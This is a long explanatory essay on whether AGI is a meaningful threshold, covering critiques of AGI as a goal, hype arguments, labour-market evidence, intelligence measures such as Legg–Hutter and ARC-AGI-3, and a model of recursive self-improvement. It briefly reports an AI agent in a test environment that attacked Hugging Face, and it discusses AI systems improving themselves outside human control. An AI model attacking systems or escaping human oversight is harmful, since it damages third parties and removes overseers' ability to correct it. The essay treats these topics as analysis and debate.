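Whether AGI is a good research goal is a separate question from whether it is a point at which everything changes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that it is a bad goal. Their paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, describes six "traps" that make it hard to choose research goals well. None is unique to AGI, but the researchers think talk of AGI makes all six worse.

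The illusion of consensus arises when people use the same word and assume they share a goal. News reports and company marketing, for example, routinely repeat claims about AGI as if everyone knew what it was. The paper contrasts this with research on fairness, where researchers widely understand that people hold incompatible values and that mathematical definitions of fairness can conflict. They can argue openly about which definition suits which case.

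A goal lottery occurs when incentives or luck select a goal that has too little scientific, engineering or social merit to justify it. The example is the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. That is a natural measure for a company, but it gives no weight to, say, looking after an elderly parent without pay. (OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also agreed on a definition based on profits.)

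Researchers build up "generality debt" when they use a tool's flexibility as an excuse to put off deciding what it is for. The name is modelled on "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody has to fix later. The paper takes an example from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions. A system advertised as a universal algorithm for any environment has no such conditions, so nobody can say when the testing is complete. The paper also lists eight things that "generality" can mean, including the variety of a system's tasks, the variety of its data, and how well it performs on new tasks.

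The other traps concern how people do research and who takes part. Vague goals can "supercharge bad science", because researchers can fit almost any result to them afterwards. Researchers who presume value-neutrality treat a choice about what society should want as a technical matter. "Normalized exclusion" leaves out people whom AI will affect and experts in the work it is supposed to take over. For instance, newspapers may report a claim that AI can replace doctors before anyone has consulted a doctor.

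The paper gives convincing examples of these problems, but they don't show that pursuing AGI makes the problems worse, because the paper doesn't compare researchers who pursue AGI with researchers who don't. Chasing benchmark scores, one of the main problems it describes, is common throughout machine learning.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether a better definition would solve the problem. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks, and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they want the field to have many goals, and they say people want AGI because it offers the whole field a single one. They add that the word now has cultural associations that a careful definition can't remove. Fortune's article on the British campaign partly supports this last point, because the article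 treated AGI and superintelligence as one thing.

A researcher could accept all of this and still believe that a dangerous threshold exists, because people can have bad reasons for pursuing something that is real. The companies with most of the money and computing power are trying to reach it anyway, so academics who gave up the goal would still have reason to study what happens if the companies succeed.

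### Who gains from the words

Other critics ask why such vague terms are so popular. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and link these to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender focus more on commerce. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "AI" itself as a marketing term, and promises of paradise and predictions of doom as two forms of the same hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a long-running cycle of excessive promises that makes a technology seem urgent before it exists, attracts investment and pushes democratic oversight aside.

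Journalists and essayists have made related complaints. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only the people building it can keep everyone safe. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy. Sinha's first example is Donald Trump's September 2026 speech to the United Nations, in which he proposed calling frontier AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it, wins.

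These critics make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that certain people gain when others believe in AGI, and there is good evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that companies have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI, since part of their market value may depend on having promised it. A president who wants to win an AI race also benefits from a term that makes winning sound decisive.

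The second claim, that AGI or superintelligence is a fiction, doesn't follow from the first. A drug company profits when people believe its drug works, which is a good reason to check its trials, but the drug may still work. Also, not everyone who takes superintelligence seriously profits from the idea. ControlAI and MIRI want to stop the companies from building it. A critic might say that warnings of doom also advertise the product, but MIRI's draft treaty would be very costly for the companies.

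The companies' forecasts of AI capabilities are hard to dismiss as marketing, because they have been more accurate than those of people with nothing to gain. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, as did the general public. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months held up well if allowed six to eighteen months. They have a worse record on predicting how AI will affect employment.

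A company's motives matter most when nobody can check its claim. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic had every reason to want that result, but a computer could verify the proof line by line, so the company's interests have no bearing on whether it is correct. Suspicion is much more useful when a company claims to have built AGI, because the company can also choose the definition.

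Some critics argue directly that superintelligence is out of reach. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and that talk of self-improving AI is a "rhetorical crutch" for avoiding the technical questions. Unlike an accusation about motives, this argument can be supported or weakened by evidence. The Riemann proof came about ten weeks later. One proof doesn't make Claude superintelligent, but it should make anyone less confident that the key innovations are all a long way off. Newport's separate point that chasing superintelligence can cause harm would hold even if superintelligence proved impossible, because companies could do a lot of damage while trying to build it.

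### Is "normal" the right word?

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is one of the fullest replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies, partly because workers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to reorganise anything. It also denies that AI progress has fixed speed limits, or that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor had called the idea "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology*.

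Later critics have often accepted that economic change will be slow but disputed what follows from it. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but says a more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any previous technology. The objection seems logically sound, since a technology can spread slowly and still change people deeply, as writing did.

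The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can do. When AI can't do a task, developers can pay people to record themselves doing it and then train on the recordings. If that works for every task, including managing other AI systems, no jobs will be left. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI can learn every task and still reject this conclusion, because they expect people to deliberately keep some work for themselves. For example, a law can require a human to answer for a decision, however good the AI is. The disagreement is then about whether such laws would last, which benchmarks can't settle.

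The word "normal" also causes problems. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives might leave most of their big decisions to AI. The poster finds it hard to see what is normal about that. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have signalled their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. They count electricity as normal, and Narayanan has since put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The education writer Watters (2026) also rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, but as a critic of AI. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell welcomed the phrase as a future slogan and expected people to misread it in constructive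 ways. That is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call an illusion of consensus, so terms that aren't about superintelligence can produce one too.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks that their best arguments concern speed and scale. These arguments are reasons to expect slower self-improvement, more uneven superintelligence and more gradual social change than enthusiasts do, but they don't show that AI is developing in a different direction. Williams adds that none of the arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts might be right.

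### What happened to the 2025 predictions

Software engineering is the best place to look for a sudden effect on jobs, because AI is more advanced there than in any other profession, people have adopted it quickly, and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. With AI agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but released only 30% more software. On this evidence, Alexander was right that people would adopt AI fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right that output would grow much less. They attribute the gap to the fact that engineers also decide what to build and take responsibility for what they deliver, while AI has mostly sped up the work between those two steps.

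Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, which found that the number of software engineers in the US is still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. They find this reassuring, partly because the study can't count people who left to work for themselves. Over three years, though, that gap would mean about 9% fewer engineers than otherwise, which is far from the sudden collapse some people expected but still matters to a graduate looking for a first job.

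Layoffs are harder to interpret. In March 2025, New York began asking companies whether AI had contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, but the companies were reporting on themselves and may have preferred not to disclose AI's role. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had already made large workforce cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. If the survey is right, the expectation of a threshold has so far led to far more job cuts than anything AI has done. This makes Jedlička's suggestion that belief in a coming threshold could itself be disruptive look more plausible.

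The wider economy has also behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In their essay answering Thompson, they report his finding that growth was average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But their prediction covers decades, so it is too early to confirm it. People who expect an intelligence explosion also tend to expect fairly ordinary job statistics until it begins, so these figures are weak evidence for one view over the other. They do count against the prediction that engineers would become unnecessary once AI wrote most of the code.

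Their prediction that AI abilities would spread quickly has also held up. By May 2026, they estimated that publicly available AI was at most a few months behind the frontier. This short gap supports their claim that no country will keep a decisive lead. It also makes dangerous abilities harder to contain, so they want governments to spend more on protecting hospitals, power grids and other weak targets.

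Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's benefits and risks appear when companies deploy it, not when they develop it, so people needn't worry so much about the speed of development. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was still in a test environment, which counts against this view. They could reply that an agent with tools and a way onto the internet is already deployed, whatever its developer calls the exercise. That would save the principle, but deployment would then begin inside the laboratory, before customers, courts or regulators could slow things down.

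Their view of AI's abilities has also changed. In 2025 they noted that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, and took this as a sign that agents couldn't work independently where mistakes were costly. A year later they described engineers who spend their days supervising coding agents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They now criticise both people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle. In drug development, for example, they argue that anyone who expects clinical trials to hold up AI's discoveries should also ask whether trials could be faster.

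The case has shifted most on self-improvement. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps through AI that improves itself. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a note that September, he argued that even if AI could do every task in most office jobs, people would remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He thinks this bottleneck also helps keep people in control, and that a closed loop in which AI improves AI without them could remove the bottleneck. He calls that loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing used in training.

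Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing how close such a loop is by giving AI agents open-ended research projects. Expert reviewers rejected the first papers the agents produced. METR's November 2026 assessment, which Williams cites, found that AI was probably already responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. These findings are compatible, since an assistant can speed up research that it couldn't do alone. Although Narayanan and Kapoor object to milestones, they are now watching for fully automated AI research, the first item on Toner's list.

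## Is there one general ability to measure?

Fully automated AI research is one specific ability, so testers can look for it directly. AGI is harder to look for, because the term implies that intelligence is something general that a system can have more or less of. If such a quantity exists, a good measure of it would settle many arguments about AGI.

### Universal intelligence

The most exact definition comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this into a formula:

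$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a stock market, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E, each multiplied by 2 to the power of −K(μ).

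Each extra bit of complexity therefore halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. This keeps the sum over infinitely many environments finite and gives most of the credit for coping with simple patterns. A program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else gets almost no credit, because the rules of chess take hundreds of bits to write down. The formula doesn't involve people, so there is no need to choose which humans to compare a machine with.

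Nobody can calculate the score, because finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs might run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. Researchers can only approximate the measure by testing an agent on a sample of environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares proposed tests, mentions one such attempt, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. This test generates interactive environments automatically.

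A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. In one language the maze takes 3 bits and the market takes 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that gets full reward in the maze and none in the market scores 0.125, while an agent that does the reverse scores about 0.001. In a language that reverses these lengths, the second agent counts as 128 times as intelligent as the first.

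For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters, because a program's length in two languages can differ by at most the length of a translator between them. But Legg and Hutter put that length in an exponent, so a translator of 1,000 bits could change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer can run, even one that always presses the same button, there is a language that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In such a language, the shortest program describes a world that gives full reward as long as the agent being tested does exactly what the favoured agent would do, and every other program is extremely long.

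Nobody would choose that language in good faith, but there is no accepted rule for choosing a fair one. *The Relativity of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion about the choice of tasks. It defines generality as average performance over a stated mix of tasks, and argues that no version of AGI is independent of the mix. It also proves that a tiny change in the mix can stop a system from qualifying as AGI, if the change brings in tasks on which the system fails badly. This is a worst case, and testers can look for it by varying the tasks.

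*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects Legg and Hutter's definition because no agent with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. But the definition only provides a scale, on which one limited agent can still score higher than another, so it doesn't require any agent to do well everywhere. The usual form of the theorem also treats all problems as equally likely, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight.

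Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best chess player in history, but they think he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one, since an ordinary computer beats him easily. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides seem right about different things. A scale that covered all possible problems would put people near the bottom and be of little use to an employer. The alternative is to measure machines on the things that people do.

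### Ten human abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its list of abilities from psychology. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory arranges human cognitive abilities in a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. They take ten abilities from the middle level: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. To measure these, they adapt the tests that psychologists give people. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and an AI that scored 100% would match a well-educated adult.

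GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57% are scores on this scale. According to Todd, GPT-5 was close to the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing. In early 2026 Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if it had software to help it work as an agent. But he doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability, and suspected that even a full score wouldn't be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to test.

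Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth. The weights make little difference when psychologists test people, because someone who does well on one ability usually does fairly well on the others. But they can make a large difference for machines. For example, if system A gets 6 out of 10 on every ability, and system B gets 10 on six abilities and 0 on the other four, including long-term memory, both score 60%. A would score 60% under any weights, but B would fall to 43% if the four abilities it lacks counted double, and rise to 75% if the other six did instead.

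The two would also fail differently at work. If each managed a six-week building project, A would do a mediocre job throughout, while B would read the contracts perfectly and then forget what it had agreed with the builders. Publishing the lowest score alongside the average would at least warn people about B. A developer might then give B a searchable diary. This might work as well as a memory in practice, though it is debatable whether it would count as one.

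### Do scores on different tests rise together?

A single score would mean more if models that did well on one test also did well on others. Researchers can check this with factor analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then look for hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the scores. If a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models, one number per model is a good summary of the table.

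In people, one general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in a set of cognitive tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Language models usually show a stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that it accounted for 65.6% of the variation across twelve tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, using 156 models and ten benchmarks (standard tests of AI). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

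The number of factors is less certain. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the comprehension factor was correlated with the other two (0.43 and 0.51), so the three weren't independent. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* also found up to three factors that were stronger than chance would produce, although the first was by far the largest.

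Even when a factor accounts for 75% of the variation in models' scores on a benchmark, the typical error in predicting a model's score from that factor is half as large as the typical difference between models. Such predictions are accurate enough to tell a frontier model from an old one, but often not to choose between two frontier models for a particular job.

Some of the correlation also comes from progress over time. Among children aged three to eighteen, vocabulary, arithmetic skill and shoe size are correlated because all three increase with age. Newer models are likewise better than older ones at almost everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tries to reduce this effect by analysing each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after September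 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. These models gained more in mathematics than in recalling facts, so it makes sense that scores on different benchmarks became less correlated. But the 64% figure comes from just four models, which, according to the paper, is too few to confirm a second factor.

Factor analysis is also limited to detecting differences between models. If every model completely lacks an ability, they all score the same on it and it doesn't affect the result. For example, the general factor would look just as strong even if no model could learn anything from a month on the job. It would also look strong if the benchmarks all tested much the same thing, which *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests may be true of many popular ones.

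A general factor may reflect something other than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac think "achievement" describes their results better, as it would for a school exam, where a good mark may be due to good teaching. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Either could make scores on different tests rise together.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number called the Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model m a capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then assumes that

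$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points more capable should score 73%, and one ten points less capable should score 27%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks. This is useful because benchmarks become too easy within a year or two and researchers have to replace them.

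But the formula gives each model only one capability score. A model that excels at mathematics but can't fill in a form might get the same score as one that is good at clerical work but can't do algebra. The Index can track general progress, but it can't show that there is one general ability, because its method assumes there is one.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for Astra

François Chollet's alternative is to test how efficiently a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to work out what its actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has at least six levels that build on one another.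 ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 135 games with 458 people, who between them solved every game.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Because the score squares this ratio, a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level. This lowers the scores of systems that try things at random. In March 2026, all the frontier models scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

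Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize tested Astra with two kinds of surrounding software, or "harness", and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports the results for each. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, OpenAI's adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

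| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up (cost to the nearest $100) | With OpenAI's adapter (cost to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,300) | 98.4% ($18,100) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |

More reasoning helped a great deal in the standard set-up but hardly at all with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. In the standard set-up, Astra seems to have spent much of its effort working out again what it had already known.

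Constantin's headline goes too far, though. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which was misleading because only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. But Astra still scored eight times as much as Sol in that set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the same two changes, keeping the reasoning and condensing the record, affected GPT-5.6. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so most of the gap between the two models must come from the models themselves.

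The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, because none of them gets custom software, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing machines with people, because people remember their earlier moves. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The choice of set-up can even reverse a ranking. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.7%, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable leads by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard set-up. Leike and Hutter's theorem about reference machines concerns imaginary agents, but these two commercial products show a mild form of the same problem.

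ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It says that a perfect score on its games isn't proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds that always respond in the same way. When it published the human results, before Astra, it called them the "receipt" showing that AGI didn't exist yet. The two statements are compatible, because learning new games as well as people do could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient.

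The score also covers only part of Chollet's definition, which accounts for how much knowledge and practice a system starts with. *ARC-AGI-3* counts a model's moves in the game, but not the reasoning between them or how many similar puzzles the model met in training. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version, the model used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. The foundation concluded that the puzzles were well represented in the training data. It designed the new games to be unlike one another and unlike existing video games, which makes training on similar puzzles less useful but can't rule it out.

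### Was Astra AGI?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra's release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society observes that neither gave a definition, test or standard of evidence, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed.

Astra's scores vary widely between benchmarks. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office automation. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, because each test's author chooses how hard to make it. Skilled people might not score 100% on AutomationBench either, so without a human score, 41.4% doesn't show that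 Astra is worse than an office worker, only that it couldn't do much of the office work in the test.

That matters for OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of tasks from paid occupations. Such a result would have been more relevant to the charter than any puzzle score. The published evidence doesn't show that Astra meets the charter's definition.

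Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would require scores for all ten abilities, including vision, hearing and long-term memory. AGI Society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed. Legg and Hutter's formula has no pass mark, so it can't settle the matter even in principle. Astra does best by Chollet's standard, at least for the kind of learning *ARC-AGI-3* tests.

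Two early promoters of the idea of AGI weren't persuaded. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power than today's models. Goertzel's test is strict, because a machine that could do everything he can, but faster, would meet many definitions of AGI. Bach, like Chollet, is concerned with efficiency, but in a system's whole training rather than its moves in a game.

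Going by other people's reports, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Astra looked impressive. But in Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Replying to Huang, he pointed to a test he had devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would count success at eight of its ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality. People can dispute the choice of tasks, but Marcus and Brundage set a pass mark in advance, which Brockman and Huang did not.

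People can also give one system credit for what another did. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model had found the proof, while Astra had formalised and checked it. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that the product Brockman was describing could have found it. The distinction would matter less under Tomašev and colleagues' idea of AGI as a network of agents, which is judged by the abilities of the group.

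### The claim that AGI already exists

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that language models were already AGI, and Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because a system must learn a great deal about the world to do it well. Once a machine has language, people can ask it to do almost anything. In humans, language is a separate faculty, and some people who lose it through brain damage can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such separation.

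This argument is only about generality, and read that way it is hard to deny. But it sets the bar for AGI so low that reaching it would do little to help people predict what comes next.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues went further, arguing in *Nature* that current models already have human-level intelligence. Part of their evidence was a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They also argued that critics demand more of machines than of people. General intelligence, they said, can't require perfection or expertise in every field, because no human has either.

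Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language alone isn't enough for intelligence. They prefer Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. They think it captures how well people adapt to unfamiliar places. The test is too strong as a general requirement, because a paralysed person can't make the coffee but is still intelligent. Their point about adapting is better. A person who doesn't speak Mandarin could learn it in a few years, and a new employee will know a lot about the firm by the end of the year. If a machine can fill its gaps in the same way, Chen and colleagues are right that the gaps don't count against it. But if it can't retain what it learns from experience, its gaps are of a different kind, and adding up the things it already knows won't remove them.

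*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definitions. The claim held only under performance-based definitions. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychology or learning new skills, and the result under economic definitions was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

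Some of that evidence is already out of date. The paper cites the best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, which scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%. The definition based on learning gave one of the strongest reasons to say that AGI had not arrived, and AI systems are now much closer to meeting it. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether a system can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones. The foundation has always said that it measures whatever gap remains between machines and people, so a new test fits its stated purpose, though a critic could accuse it of moving the goalposts. If its designers one day can't find any puzzle that ordinary people solve and machines don't, that would be better evidence of AGI than a perfect score on any of their tests.

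## Does reaching human level lead to a sudden jump?

Test scores mostly rise gradually, but people who talk about "achieving AGI" tend to picture it happening on a particular day. Once a point on a scale has a name, it is easy to assume that something changes there. Some named points do mark an abrupt change, such as the boiling point of water, but people become legal adults at eighteen without growing up overnight. The name "AGI" doesn't indicate whether reaching human level would bring a sudden change.

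People who expect a jump argue that AI could take over AI research and build its own successors. This argument doesn't depend on what the level is called.

### Good's argument and Thorstad's objections

I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that those machines would be even better designers. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky extended the argument in the 2000s and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

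The first step is hard to fault, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. If the first redesign made a machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, no machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the original. Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably" for the same reason, and add that a shortage of something other than intelligence could also limit the process.

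The philosopher David Thorstad argues for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He says good ideas get harder to find, and gives the example that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that explosive growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess, where ratings rose in roughly a straight line. Thorstad adds that growth faces physical limits and that some stages of research can't be sped up. He thinks the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered.

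These objections show that an intelligence explosion would not "unquestionably" happen, but they are weaker as arguments that it won't. Chip density kept doubling for decades, even as new ideas became harder to find, because the industry kept hiring. If AI does the research, better software enlarges the workforce without anyone hiring or training people. The chess example also depends on the scale used. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. The open question is whether researchers become more productive faster than ideas become harder to find.

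### A model of the feedback

A simple model shows what decides the race. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of given hardware, and let R be all the research done on it so far. Suppose that

$$S = R^{\,r}$$

The exponent r is the number of times software doubles each time accumulated research doubles. If ideas quickly get harder to find, r is small. Once AI takes over the research, software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same machines, so accumulated research, R, grows at a rate equal to the software level, S.

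Each doubling of R takes twice as much research as the one before, but the AI doing it is 2^r times as productive. The doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, that is about 0.87. With r = 0.7, it is about 1.23. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go like this:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
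| Tenth doubling of R | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| Improvement in software over that time | about 4,100-fold | about 1,000-fold | 128-fold |

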